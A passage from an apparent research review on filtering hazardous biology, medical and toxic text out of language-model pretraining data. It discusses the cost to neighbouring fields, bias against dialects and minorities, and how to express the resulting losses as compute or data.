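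Each of the four filters removed more sequences than the one before. The narrowest removed proteins from families of viruses that infect humans, 0.11% of the sequences. The second removed proteins from virus families that infect any organism whose cells have a nucleus, such as plants and animals. The third removed all viral proteins, 0.9% of the sequences, and the widest also removed non-viral proteins that resemble viral ones, 4.8% in total. Every model trained for the same number of steps.

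At 650 million parameters, the narrowest filter raised the loss on viral proteins by 0.10 and the widest by 0.16, so the models gave the correct amino acid 10% to 15% less probability. The loss on non-viral proteins rose or fell by at most 0.008 at every model size. Maiwald and colleagues also set a margin of 0.02 and showed statistically that the change in the non-viral average lay within it, a test that the experiments on text had not included.

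Removing all viral proteins from the training data reduced performance on viral proteins more in larger models, while performance on other proteins held up. In one test, models predicted which mutations would harm a protein and which it would tolerate, and were scored by how well their predictions correlated with laboratory measurements. Between the smallest model and the largest, the score on viral proteins rose by 0.196 without filtering but by only 0.071 with it. On non-viral proteins, the gains were almost equal, at 0.232 and 0.231.

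A third test measured how well the models' internal activations could be used to predict which distant parts of a protein touch when it folds. At 3 billion parameters, filtering lowered precision on viral proteins by 2.8 percentage points and raised it on non-viral ones by 0.6. That gain is statistically significant across proteins, but the researchers trained each model only once, so a different random seed might have removed it.

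"Non-viral" covers everything from bacteria to whales, and most of it is very different from the viral proteins the filter targets. The closest thing to a neighbouring field in this experiment is the virus families that a narrower filter leaves in. At 650 million parameters, removing some families did little harm to performance on the others. When performance on a remaining family did seem to drop, that family usually had few test sequences, so its average was unreliable. A model apparently learns little about one virus family from the proteins of another. Text is probably different, because a paper on one virus explains receptors, immune cells and laboratory methods that matter for many others.

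The reassuring average for non-viral proteins could hide worse performance in another neighbouring domain, the non-viral relatives of viral proteins. The widest filter removed about 1.9 million of these relatives, roughly 4% of all non-viral proteins. If the test sample of 3,000 non-viral proteins has the same share, it contains about 120 of them. If loss on these rose by 0.15, nearly as much as on the viral proteins themselves, the average over the whole sample would rise by only 0.006, which is within the range Maiwald and colleagues observed. They would need to score the relatives separately to detect such a rise.

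MMLU has the same weakness. About 3% of its test questions are on high-school or college biology, so a ten-point drop in biology would lower the overall score by about 0.3 points, which a developer who looks only at the total would take for noise.

### Why some experiments find a loss and others do not

The medical experiments are the most directly comparable because they used the same corpus and nearly the same target. Their filters were also similar in breadth, since Rathi and Radford's document classifier flagged 18% of documents and Glarou and Jaggi removed 20% of tokens. Yet Rathi and Radford saw at most a slight drop in biology performance, while Glarou and Jaggi measured a clear one. Much of this disagreement probably comes from the different ways they measured performance.

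An unfiltered model might give the correct answer to a biology question a probability of 2% and each wrong answer 1%. If filtering lowers all of these probabilities by 36%, the correct answer falls to about 1.3% and the wrong ones to 0.64%. Task loss rises by 0.44, as in Glarou and Jaggi's largest model, but accuracy doesn't change because the correct answer is still the most probable. Both findings can therefore be true of the same model. Rathi and Radford's own experiments also suggest this. When they measured loss on biology articles instead of exam accuracy, they found that filtering raised the loss, and that removing more text raised it further.

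Whether loss or accuracy is the more useful measure depends on the product. In a multiple-choice quiz, the lower probabilities might never matter. Loss is more useful for a biology tutor, which has to produce the right term without seeing a list of options. A model that gives the term a third less probability will sometimes write something else.

The loss also depends on how much neighbouring text the filter removes along with its target, and the percentage of the corpus removed is a poor guide to this. Glarou and Jaggi's filter removed a fifth of all tokens, and much of that was not medicine. The word list that O'Brien and colleagues used removed less than a tenth of the documents, but its target was a far smaller subject, so to remove that much it had to take out a good deal of ordinary molecular biology. None of the papers on text reports what share of the corpus's benign biology its filter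 removed. A developer could estimate that share before training by running the filter over a labelled sample of biology documents.

The studies also differed in what replaced the filtered text. Chen and colleagues drew other documents from a larger pool, while Glarou and Jaggi trained on more of the surviving corpus, in which medicine and probably biology had become scarcer. O'Brien and colleagues paired their weaker filter with replacement documents from biology and related sciences, and the resulting model scored 1.6 points higher on MMLU than the one trained with the stricter filter. The replacement text and the more lenient filtering in mid-training may each explain part of that advantage.

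Scale is the hardest of these influences to judge. The loss in the target grows with model size in the protein experiments and in Rathi and Radford's. Ethan Roland and colleagues found the same in text models with up to 5 billion parameters, according to Maiwald and colleagues. The loss in neighbouring fields does not show this trend. In Glarou and Jaggi's models, the damage to biology was about as large at 1 billion parameters as at 113 million, and in the protein experiments the average for non-viral proteins stayed flat across model sizes.

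These ranges are narrow, however, and all of these models are small by current standards. A model can lose only what it would otherwise have learned. In the protein experiments, retroviruses accounted for about three quarters of the viral loss at 3 billion parameters, and they were also the family that the unfiltered model predicted best. Similarly, filtering could keep a large text model from understanding gene regulation, which a small one would never have understood anyway, and tests of advanced biology would detect that loss. But a larger model also learns more from each remaining document, so it may compensate better for what the filter removed. Matched runs at 6.9 billion parameters, where the baseline answers fewer than half of MMLU's questions correctly, can't show which effect would be stronger in a model like those that companies now deploy.

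At that size, at least, some of the missing measurements would take little compute. O'Brien and colleagues have published the weights of their unfiltered and filtered models, including one that their results table omits. Its filter was much more lenient, removing only 0.94% of the main-stage documents and 2.02% of the mid-training documents. Without training any new models, anyone with a few graphics processors could give all of these models a thousand or more benign biology questions and compare the answers question by question. This would show whether the stricter filter harmed performance on biology in particular, and whether the most lenient one avoided that harm.

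## Choosing how much to remove

A developer who filters with a classifier has to choose its threshold. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii et al., 2026), for example, scores documents from 0 (safe) to 5 (very harmful) and treats anything from 3 up as harmful, which flags 5.5% of a 500-billion-token corpus. Raising the threshold to 4 would flag less text but miss more of what is harmful, while lowering it to 2 would catch more harmful text along with more text that only resembles it.

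A filter's recall is the share of the target text that it removes, and its precision is the share of the removed text that belongs to the target. Lowering the threshold raises recall and usually lowers precision. The developer can't tell from either number which benign text the filter removes.

### An invented corpus

Suppose a corpus has 1,000 billion tokens, of which 10 billion are dual-use virology and 50 billion are neighbouring biology. The filter removes 95% of the virology, but also 30% of the neighbouring biology and 0.5% of everything else.

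| Domain | Tokens in corpus | Share removed | Tokens removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 10 billion | 95% | 9.5 billion |
| Adjacent | 50 billion | 30% | 15.0 billion |
| General | 940 billion | 0.5% | 4.7 billion |
| Total | 1,000 billion | 2.9% | 29.2 billion |

Precision is 9.5 / 29.2, or about a third. The filter wrongly removes only half a percent of general text, but there is so much general text that this amounts to half as many tokens as the virology it removes. Most of the mistakes are in biology, which makes up 5% of the corpus and more than half of what the filter removes.

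If a developer reported only that the filter removed 2.9% of the corpus, the filter would sound nearly harmless, even though it removed 30% of the biology text. A second filter could remove the same 9.5 billion tokens of virology but spread its mistakes evenly, taking 2% of the biology and 2% of the general text. It would also remove 29.2 billion tokens in total, with the same precision and recall. The share of the corpus removed is therefore a poor measure of a filter's harm, and precision isn't much better. The share of adjacent text removed, in this case biology, is a more useful measure.

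Real filters behave more like the first one. A classifier learns from examples which features of a text go with the target, and in virology those features include words like "capsid" and "host cell", which textbooks also use. A virology textbook therefore scores close to the threshold, and a small change in the threshold can decide whether it stays in the data. Contract law scores close to zero and would stay in even if the developer moved the threshold a long way.

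For the same reason, the lost 30% isn't a random sample of biology. The filter might remove nearly everything on viral replication and almost nothing on plants. If the loss were random, the model could still learn most of each topic from the remaining text. An average over the whole field hides these differences, so it makes sense to calculate the removal rate separately for each subfield.

Suppose the developer tries a higher threshold, at which the filter catches only 80% of the virology but removes just 10% of the biology and 0.1% of the rest. It removes 13.9 billion tokens, and precision rises to 57%. Going back to the lower threshold removes another 15.3 billion tokens, only about a tenth of them virology, but cuts the virology left in the corpus from 2 billion tokens to 0.5 billion. Whether that is worth losing another 10 billion tokens of biology depends on how much a model can learn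 from the remaining virology, which the developer can find out only by training models.

Rathi and Radford usually set their threshold where it maximises the F1 score, a kind of average of precision and recall that is low if either is low. This is a reasonable default for comparing classifiers. In the invented corpus, the milder setting has the higher F1 score, 0.67 against 0.48. But F1 doesn't reflect how dangerous the missed text is, or whether the text removed by mistake was about immunology or football.

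Precision can be much lower than a third. For *Mitigating harm in language models with conditional-likelihood filtration* (2021), Ngo, Raterink and colleagues wrote short sentences typical of the racist and jingoistic rhetoric they wanted to remove. They appended each sentence to the opening of every document and used a language model to calculate its probability there, expecting a racist sentence to be more probable after a racist page. Eleven of their colleagues then labelled a sample. Of the text the method flagged for removal, 9.4% was harmful, 5.9% discussed or argued against harmful views, and 83.2% was harmless. Of the text it didn't flag, 0.7% was harmful. If the flagged text was the top-scoring tenth of the corpus, as their description suggests, removing it would have caught about 61% of the harmful text. They settled on a higher threshold, which removed 3.7% of the data, but they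 don't give its precision.

### Tightening a toxicity filter

In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) scored the pages of C4, a large corpus of cleaned web pages, with Perspective API, a classifier that estimates the probability that a reader would find a comment toxic. They filtered the pages at three thresholds and trained models with 1.4 billion parameters on what remained. To measure the benefit, they had each model continue each harmless prompt 25 times and counted how often at least one continuation scored above 0.5. The last two columns give the loss on the pages with the lowest and highest toxicity scores.

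| Threshold | Documents kept | Prompts with a toxic continuation | Loss, least toxic pages | Loss, most toxic pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 100% | 44% | 2.30 | 2.62 |
| 0.2 | 85% | 28% | 2.33 | 3.16 |
| 0.1 | 57% | 20% | 2.32 | 3.28 |
| 0.05 | 22% | 17% | 2.47 | 3.52 |

The first step removed 15% of the documents and lowered the toxicity rate by 16 points. The second removed another 28% and lowered the rate by 8 points, and the third removed another 35% and lowered it by 3. The reductions probably shrank because pages with lower scores are less likely to be toxic. If a classifier built for online comments gives accurate probabilities for web pages, a page that scores between 0.05 and 0.1 has at most a one-in-ten chance of being toxic, so at least nine in ten of the pages removed in the last step were presumably harmless. Even the mildest threshold removed about 25 times as many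 pages as the classifier rated more likely toxic than not.

Filtering removes little ordinary text until the last step, which leaves the model about as good at predicting text as an unfiltered model a third of its size. Accuracy on LAMBADA falls from 50.1% to 34.9%.

The benefit of the stricter settings may also be smaller than it looks, because the same classifier was used to filter the training data and score the results. When Welbl and colleagues asked people to judge the output of heavily detoxified models, they rated most of the continuations that the classifier still scored as very likely toxic as non-toxic. The word "gay" appeared in 30% of the strictest model's continuations that scored above 0.5. A developer who tightened the filter further to lower these scores would partly be training the model to avoid that word.

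Some of the measured drop in performance after filtering may come from the benchmarks. Ngo and colleagues found that 2.3% of the examples in One Billion Word, a standard test of text prediction, contain words from their blocklist. A model that had never seen those words would do worse on these examples, and its lower score would count against the filter. To test this, they trained two small models, one on unfiltered text and one on text filtered with the blocklist, and scored both with and without these examples.

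The filtered model's perplexity was 10% higher than the unfiltered model's, both on the full test and after Ngo and colleagues dropped the examples. On LAMBADA, the filtered model was about 3 points less accurate either way. These results suggest that the gap came from something other than the dropped examples, probably the loss of useful text that the blocklist removed. Ngo and colleagues still warn that such benchmarks may give models higher scores for being more harmful, which is a fair worry about benchmarks in general.

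### The trade-off curve

For a knowledge filter, a developer can train one model at each threshold and plot its loss on the target domain, such as virology, against its loss on an adjacent domain, such as biology. A mild threshold gives a point near the unfiltered model, and stricter thresholds usually raise both losses. The curve through these points shows how much the biology loss rises for each increase in the virology loss. The developer can then compare two filtering methods at the same virology loss, even if they remove very different amounts of text.

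Rathi and Radford drew such curves for medicine and biology, using models with 521 million parameters and removing between 3% and 50% of all tokens. They tested a document filter and a token filter. Across the range they tried, when the two filters did equal damage to medicine, the token filter did less damage to biology. They show the curves only in a chart, so the size of the difference is hard to state as a number.

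The likely reason is how medical text is spread through the corpus. Only about half the tokens in the documents that the document classifier flagged were medical, so the document filter removed the other half needlessly. It also missed a good deal of medical text, because only 23% of documents contain no medical tokens and many contain just a few. For example, a history of a war might include a paragraph on typhoid, which only a token filter can remove while keeping the rest of the document.

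A classifier's F1 score can be a poor guide to how well it works as a filter. On test documents, the document classifier had an F1 score of 0.94 and the token classifier 0.89, yet the token classifier made the better filter. The document classifier had an easier task, since it was scored as correct for recognising a medical article even if half the article could have stayed.

Glarou and Jaggi also compared the two methods, but at settings that raised medicine loss by different amounts. In their models with 521 million parameters, hiding 15% of the tokens raised task loss by 2.61 in medicine and 0.72 in biology, compared with 1.37 and 0.40 for the document filter. The ratio of the biology increase to the medicine increase is similar for both methods, at 0.28 and 0.29, as it is at the other three model sizes.

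Token filtering probably saves some biology for the same loss of medicine, although it appears to save none in these results. A document filter would have to remove many more documents to raise the medical loss by 2.61, and the additional documents would contain less medicine. By then it would probably raise the biology loss by more than 0.72, but nobody has run that comparison on these models. Token filtering did slightly more harm on general subjects, raising the loss by 0.12, compared with 0.01 for document filtering.

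### Two ways to hide a token

The classifier might flag the words from "drained" to "syringe" in the sentence "The vet drained the abscess with a syringe and sent the farmer a bill". Ordinary training adds up the losses for every token in the sentence and adjusts the weights to reduce the total.

Under loss masking, the model still processes the whole sentence, but the program leaves out the losses for the flagged words, so the sentence doesn't train the model to produce "abscess" after "drained the". The model can still use "abscess" and "syringe" to predict "bill". If they help, the program adjusts the weights to make better use of them, and the model learns something about what the words mean without learning to produce them.

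Token removal prevents this by replacing each flagged word with a placeholder before the model reads the sentence. It also excludes the placeholders from the loss. The model learns nothing about abscesses from the sentence, but it has to predict the text about the farmer and the bill with those words missing.

In Rathi and Radford's experiments, removal was more thorough than masking. Their largest model trained with removal predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the compute. An attacker fine-tuning the model on medical articles also needed roughly four times as much text to undo removal as to undo masking. Removal makes the surrounding text somewhat less coherent, so masking may suit a developer who cares more about the adjacent field and less about attackers.

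A developer can also mask the loss on whole documents. Minder and colleagues do this for their filtered model, which receives the harmful documents as input but isn't trained to predict them. Its batches therefore match the unfiltered model's, which makes the comparison cleaner. The model should learn very little from a document whose loss is fully masked.

### When the labels are wrong

A token classifier learns from labelled tokens, and no existing dataset supplies the millions it needs. Rathi and Radford labelled theirs with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks down a language model's internal activity into thousands of features, many of which respond to a recognisable kind of text. They chose 600 features that respond to medical text. A token counts as medical if it strongly activates at least two of them, or if it weakly activates one and is next to a token already counted as medical.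 The second rule is meant to catch whole phrases, such as "insert the catheter", as well as the obvious keyword.

They then trained a small classifier on these labels, and it disagrees with the labels on about 11% of tokens. To measure the effect of such errors, they randomly flipped some of the classifier's decisions and trained models on the resulting data. Even a few more errors made filtering considerably less effective. Further errors had a diminishing effect because the filter was already performing badly.

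In the invented corpus, for example, if a tenth of the filter's decisions flip at random, the amount of virology left in nearly triples, from 0.5 billion to 1.4 billion tokens, although recall only falls from 95% to 86%. The amount of general text removed by mistake rises from 4.7 billion to about 98 billion tokens.

Real classifiers make systematic mistakes, which could be worse for safety than random ones. A classifier that had never seen anything about one family of viruses might let through every document on it, and the model could then learn that family well, even if the classifier's overall accuracy was high. Random mistakes would leave only scattered documents on each topic, which are probably harder to learn from.

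A developer with a poor classifier can lower the threshold until it catches nearly all the target text, though this also removes a lot of benign text. Rathi and Radford found that this can work if the model is large enough. Their filter targeted medical text and removed almost all of it but only part of everything else, and a larger model can learn the benign subjects from what is left. They also found that more aggressive filters made models worse in all areas.

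I would expect this approach to work better for general subjects than for adjacent ones.

If the filter removes 80% of a 50-billion-token field, the remaining 10 billion tokens will mostly be those least like the text it targets, and a large model can't recover a topic that is completely missing from the data.

Improving the classifier is the safer option. Rathi and Radford compared several classifiers, each set to remove exactly 20% of the tokens, and the more accurate ones gave a better trade-off between medicine and other subjects. The labels can be fairly coarse. When they labeled every token with its document's label and trained a token classifier on those labels, the filter was only slightly worse. Token classifiers trained on a weaker classifier's labels outperformed that classifier, while document classifiers trained the same way did worse than it.

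### Who goes missing

Toxicity filters also have an adjacent domain, and much of it is text by or about particular groups of people. Researchers documented this in several 2021 papers.

C4 excluded every page that contained any word from a list originally meant to keep a search engine's suggestions clean. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) rebuilt the corpus without this filter to see what it had removed. The filter had removed 8% of the documents but 21% of the tokens, because a long document has more chances to contain a listed word. Only 31% of a sample of the removed documents were largely sexual. Others were about science, medicine, law or politics.

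Dodge and colleagues also estimated each document's dialect, using a statistical model trained on tweets and census data. The list removed 42% of the documents in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those in White-aligned English. A model trained on tweets will misjudge some web pages, but those errors would have to be very lopsided to produce a gap this wide. African American English was already scarce in C4 before filtering, at about 0.11% of documents by the same figures, so a model had much less of it to spare. It makes up 0.07% of the filtered documents.

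Of the identity terms checked, those for sexual orientation were the most likely to be filtered out. In a small sample read by hand, 22% of the removed documents mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual. Several were about same-sex marriage.

A classifier can consider context, so it may do better than a word list, but it learns from the judgements of the people who labelled its examples. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) gives two reasons why those examples can be misleading. Annotators who don't know African American English often mistake it for rudeness. And because a lot of abuse is aimed at minorities, words like "gay" and "Muslim" appear unusually often in toxic comments, so the classifier learns to associate the words themselves with toxicity.

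Xu and colleagues tested ways of detoxifying a finished model rather than pretraining filters, but their methods rely on the same sort of labelled data. One method roughly doubled the model's perplexity on harmless tweets in White-aligned English and more than quadrupled it on harmless tweets that mention minorities. At the strongest settings of another method, the model's perplexity was almost 400 times as high on African American English as on White-aligned English, compared with about three times as high for the original model.

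Welbl and colleagues found the same pattern, in a milder form, with pretraining filters. Filtering raised the loss more on tweets in African American English than on those in White-aligned English, which widened a gap already present in the unfiltered model. In sentences from Wikipedia, filtering harmed predictions most for text about Hispanic Americans. The unfiltered model had predicted this text better than text about European Americans, so the filter introduced a new disadvantage.

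The differences were smaller in a more recent test. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025) ran seven filters over samples of Common Crawl and counted how many mentions of well-known people each one removed. It grouped the people by gender and by origin. The "post-colonial" group covers people from formerly colonised countries and minorities such as African Americans.

| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
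|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word list used for C4 | 2.3% | 1.6% | 4.2% | 3.0% |
| Hate-speech word list | 0.4% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Perspective API | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% |
| FastText toxicity classifier | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| Profanity-check classifier | 0.21% | 0.22% | 0.89% | 0.52% |
| Similarity to Wikipedia | 15.1% | 17.2% | 12.7% | 11.2% |
| Similarity to pages shared on Reddit | 44.6% | 42.6% | 33.1% | 33.4% |

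Stranisci and Hardmeier conclude that the first five filters, which target harmful text, consistently make women less visible. The difference is clear for three of these filters but negligible for Perspective API at the high threshold used in the study. Some of the removed text was what the filters were meant to catch, since the most commonly removed occupation among Western women was pornographic actor.

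The effect on the overall balance is small. Women account for 21.5% of the mentions before filtering and 21.2% after the C4 word list, the harshest of the five. These figures cover only people famous enough to have an entry in Wikidata, Wikipedia's sister database. Text about them is mostly in standard English, so the figures don't measure whether today's filters still remove dialects at the rates Dodge and colleagues found.

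The last two filters select for quality rather than against harm, and they remove more mentions of men. They can't replace a toxicity filter: the one based on Wikipedia removed 15% of all sentences but less than 10% of those the other filters had flagged as harmful, so it was more likely to keep harmful text than ordinary text.

The choice of toxicity filter also matters a great deal, because different filters flag different text. Profanity-check flagged only 36% of the sentences that the FastText classifier flagged. A developer therefore can't learn much about one filter from the removal rate of another, and outsiders often can't measure the removal rate at all. Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and found that developers have recently tended not to release their filters or the filtered data. Google's report on Gemma, for example, has only a short, general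 passage on how the company removed harmful text.

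## Converting a loss into compute and data

Suppose a filter for dual-use virology raises a model's loss on biology articles by 0.01. The model now gives a typical token about 1% less probability, but the developer can't tell from that whether the damage is trivial or serious. Shilov and colleagues explain that a model with a loss of 10 is close to guessing and needs only a little training to reach 9, whereas going from 3 to 2 takes far more. Undoing a rise of 0.01 therefore takes more training in a good model than in a bad one. Developers already budget for compute and text, so they can compare losses more easily in those units.

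Running the filter usually takes little compute. O'Brien and colleagues put more than 400 million documents through theirs with less than 1% extra compute. The larger drawback, if there is one, is that the model learns less biology from the same training compute.

### Matching a filtered run to an unfiltered one

To measure how much the filter harms the model's knowledge of biology, the developer trains several unfiltered models of increasing size and fits a curve to their loss on biology articles as a function of training compute. The developer then uses the curve to find the compute C′ at which an unfiltered model would have the same loss as the filtered model. If the filtered model used compute C, the ratio C/C′ is called the loss-matched compute slowdown. A slowdown of 2 means an unfiltered model would have reached the same loss with half the compute, while a slowdown of 1 means the filter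 did no harm to biology. The developer repeats the calculation for each domain, hoping for a large slowdown in the target domain and a slowdown near 1 everywhere else.

For example, suppose the loss is proportional to C^(−0.05), an exponent chosen for illustration. Doubling the compute then lowers the loss by 3.4%. If the filtered model's loss is 1% higher than that of an unfiltered model with the same compute, the slowdown is

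C / C′ = 1.01^(1/0.05) = 1.01^20 ≈ 1.22

Offsetting a 1% increase in loss takes about 22% more compute. For a model with a loss of 2.5, a rise of 0.01 is a 0.4% increase, which takes about 8% more compute to offset (a slowdown of about 1.08).

This calculation assumes that the loss could fall to zero with enough compute. It can't, because nobody could predict every word of an article from the words before it. Suppose half of the loss is irreducible in this sense, and only the other half shrinks with compute. The filter can't have changed the irreducible half, so a 1% rise in the total is a 2% rise in the rest:

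C / C′ = 1.02^20 ≈ 1.49

The same measurement is now equivalent to 49% more compute, so the price of a loss depends heavily on the curve the developer fits.

Some of that gap comes from using the same exponent in both calculations, which makes the second curve only half as steep at this point. If the developer fitted both kinds of curve to the same runs, the curve that treats half the loss as irreducible would need an exponent of about 0.10 to match the measured slope. The slowdown would then be 1.02^10, which is 1.22 again. For a small increase in loss, the slope near the filtered run therefore matters more than the form of the curve, and the developer can measure that slope by training unfiltered models of similar size. For a large increase, the form matters a great deal. If the filtered model's loss were 50% higher, the two curves would give slowdowns of about 3,300 and 1,000.

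Estimates of small slowdowns are also sensitive to noise. If two runs on identical data differed by 0.5% in loss by chance, the developer would calculate a slowdown of 1.10 when the true value was 1.

Shilov and colleagues made this conversion for their Wikipedia models. They fitted a power law with no irreducible loss term to four unfiltered models, ranging from 34 million to 254 million parameters. One filter removed only biology articles, and a wider one also removed medicine, chemistry and earth science. They report the share of compute that filtering effectively wasted, which the table restates as a slowdown.

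| Test articles | Biology removed | Biology, medicine, chemistry and earth science removed |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | 20 | 25 |
| Medicine, chemistry, earth science | 1.08 | 3.0 |
| Culture, geography, history | 0.91 | 0.87 |

The wider filter seems a poor tradeoff. It raised the slowdown in biology by only a quarter but nearly tripled that in the neighbouring fields, most of whose articles it had removed. The narrow filter left those fields in the corpus, so its slowdown of 1.08 comes only from losing biology articles. Shilov and colleagues expect that a perfect filter, which would also remove the biology inside other articles, would do more damage. The figures below 1 reflect the filtered models' extra training on general subjects.

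### From 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters

Rathi and Radford used the same measure on a series of medical filters, with models from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. For their largest model, the slowdown on medical articles was over 7,000-fold with token removal and around 30-fold with document filtering. Token removal replaces flagged words with a placeholder. The slowdown grew with model size for both methods.

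The slowdown grew because the filtered models' loss on medicine fell more slowly as compute increased. Suppose the exponent is 0.05 without filtering and 0.04 with it. Then C′, the compute an unfiltered model needs to match the loss of a filtered model trained with compute C, grows only as C^0.8. The slowdown, C/C′, therefore grows as C^0.2, or by a factor of about 1.6 for every tenfold increase in compute.

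With these exponents, the slowdown also understates how much more compute a filtered model would need to catch up. A filtered model with a slowdown of 30 is as good as an unfiltered one that used a thirtieth of the compute. To match an unfiltered model that used the same compute, it would need about 70 times as much compute as it has already used, because its own curve is flatter. So if the slowdown in biology is 1.2, 20% more training on the same filtered text may not be enough to close the gap.

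The figure of 30 is better supported than the 7,000. Rathi and Radford increased the training text in proportion to model size, so compute grew with the square of the number of parameters, and their largest model used almost 900 times as much compute as their smallest. With a slowdown of 30, the largest filtered model matches an unfiltered model of about 330 million parameters, which is well within the range of sizes they trained. With a slowdown of 7,000, it would match a model of about 22 million parameters, which is smaller than any they trained, so they appear to have extended the curve beyond their data. As the worked example shows, the form of the curve can change a slowdown of that size severalfold.

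Loss may also make token filtering look more effective than it is. Rathi and Radford call loss a "somewhat 'privileged'" measure of loss masking, which never trains the model to produce the flagged words, so the model gives them very low probabilities regardless of what else it has learned. The medical exams were probably too hard to distinguish the filtered models, since document filtering and token removal both lowered scores to about chance even though their slowdowns differ by a factor of more than 200. On open-ended medical questions, with another language model judging the answers, token filtering did much more damage than document filtering.

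A developer deciding whether the medical slowdown is worth having also needs to know the slowdown in biology. Rathi and Radford plot it on a chart, where it is far smaller than the medical one, but give no number. The best published number for a neighbouring field is the 1.08 from Wikipedia, which comes from a much smaller model and a different filter.

### Extending the curve to the largest models

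Rathi and Radford's largest run took about 4 × 10²⁰ arithmetic operations. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, put the largest pretraining runs near 5 × 10²⁶, more than a million times as many. Extending a fitted line that far does not give a reliable number.

The slowdown in the target domain may not keep growing. Rathi and Radford warn that it could eventually shrink, because a very capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few documents that the filter misses, or from examples that a user supplies in the prompt. Even in small models, the loss on the target falls quickly when a few target documents get past the filter, as Glarou and Jaggi note. Shilov and colleagues point to research on data poisoning, in which someone plants text in a corpus to change a model's behaviour. The number of planted documents needed stays roughly constant as models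 grow. If the same holds for hazardous knowledge, a filter that misses a fixed share of an ever larger corpus will eventually miss enough documents for a model to learn it.

The slowdown in a neighbouring field could also change with scale, and small experiments might not reveal it. Suppose the exponent for biology is 0.050 without the filter and 0.049 with it. This difference would change the ratio of the two losses by only 0.7% across the range of model sizes Rathi and Radford trained. If it persisted up to the largest runs, it would turn a slowdown of 1.08 into one of about 1.4.

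In Glarou and Jaggi's experiments, the damage to biology stayed the same size as models grew. Even so, making up for such damage can take more compute in larger models, because they improve less from the same amount of added compute.

*General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) argues that general progress can make up for missing text on a particular subject. That would help a large model recover the biology a filter removed by mistake and some of the virology it removed on purpose.

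The ranking of methods seems more likely to hold for larger models than the size of any slowdown, since token filtering had the larger medical slowdown at every size that Rathi and Radford tried. A developer planning a large run could calculate the biology slowdown at three or four smaller sizes and look for a trend. If it rises from 1.02 to 1.05 to 1.08, the developer should expect a higher figure for the large model but could not say how much higher.

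### Pricing a loss in text

A developer can also express a loss as an amount of missing text. Using their bilingual stories, Shilov and colleagues trained ordinary models on all the English text plus increasing amounts of Spanish, and recorded the loss on Spanish for each amount. The resulting curve converts any loss on Spanish into a number of tokens. They trained another model with a method that confines unwanted knowledge to a removable part of the network. Its training data included 144 million Spanish tokens that were not labelled as Spanish, but its loss on Spanish matched that of an ordinary model trained on only 965,000.

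The same method would work for a neighbouring field such as biology. The developer could remove different random fractions of the biology text, train a small model on each version, and find the fraction whose removal does as much damage as the filter. If the filter removed 30% of the biology text but did as much damage as removing a random 50%, it must have removed documents that were more useful than average.

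Other researchers measure how much training it takes to restore the filtered knowledge. Maiwald and colleagues fine-tune a filtered protein model until it performs as well as the unfiltered one, then convert the compute used into the dollar cost of chip time. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* measures the amount of text instead. In some of its experiments, models trained without one domain, or with most of one programming language filtered out, continue training on unfiltered text. The paper reports how many tokens they need to close part of the gap, relative to the number an unfiltered model needed to reach the same accuracy from scratch. These measures are useful to a developer who may later want to restore some biology knowledge for approved users.

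### When unique text runs short

Removing text does not cause a shortage if the developer has more than the model can use. A common rule of thumb for using compute efficiently is to train on about 20 tokens of text per parameter. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes the data for a recent model, lists 19.5 trillion unique tokens after rule-based filtering, excluding text in languages other than English. Under the rule of thumb, a model with a trillion parameters would use roughly all of it once. A training run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations would need about 41 trillion tokens, so the model would have to be trained on everything about twice.

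Developers often train smaller models for longer because smaller models are cheaper to run. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto take a ratio of 600 tokens per parameter from the DeepSeek V4 model. At that ratio, training with the same compute would take more than eleven passes over the 19.5 trillion tokens.

A model learns less from each further pass over the same text. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues found that the returns diminish after about four passes, according to Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto. But in *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* (2025), Alex Fang and colleagues found that, with an adjusted training recipe, up to ten passes over a strictly filtered corpus could beat a single pass over a corpus ten times as large that contained it and was filtered more loosely. They conclude that filtering for quality is worthwhile whatever the compute budget.

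Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto reach the opposite conclusion for very large budgets. They drew a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl and passed it through five quality filters:

| Filter | Share of tokens kept |
|---|---|
| At least two common English words | 50.4% |
| Little repeated text | 45.3% |
| English only | 28.2% |
| RefinedWeb, which combines these and similar rules | 13% |
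| DCLM-Baseline, which adds deduplication and a quality classifier | 2.1% |

They trained models of several sizes on each version, for as many passes as gave the best result, and measured the loss on three collections of cleaner text. For models with at least 330 million parameters, the unfiltered sample eventually gave a lower loss than all five filtered versions. The strictest filter had left only about 14 million tokens, so they repeated the comparison with 100 million tokens that passed that filter, and the unfiltered sample still gave a lower loss.

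Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto also added junk text to the training data. Random strings of letters did little harm to large models, and web pages with their words shuffled even helped, given enough training. A shuffled page about France still has "France" and "Paris" close together. They suggest that a large model can handle bad text in components that don't interfere with what it learns from good text, while a small model lacks the capacity to do so.

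The advantage of unfiltered text takes longer to appear when the pool of text is larger. A 1-billion-parameter model trained on unfiltered text overtook one trained on RefinedWeb after about one pass over a sample of 670 million tokens, three passes over 2 billion, and ten over 10 billion. The paper extends this trend to a pool of 240 trillion tokens and predicts that unfiltered text would overtake RefinedWeb at around 10³⁰ operations. That is about 2,000 times its figure for the largest current training runs, though it cites a forecast that runs will reach 10²⁹ by 2030. It does not estimate a crossover at full scale for the other four filters.

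Fang and colleagues' result does not contradict this, because they compare corpora at the same compute, while Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto compare the best each corpus can achieve with any amount of compute. Mohri and colleagues also expect filtering to remain important wherever compute is the bottleneck.

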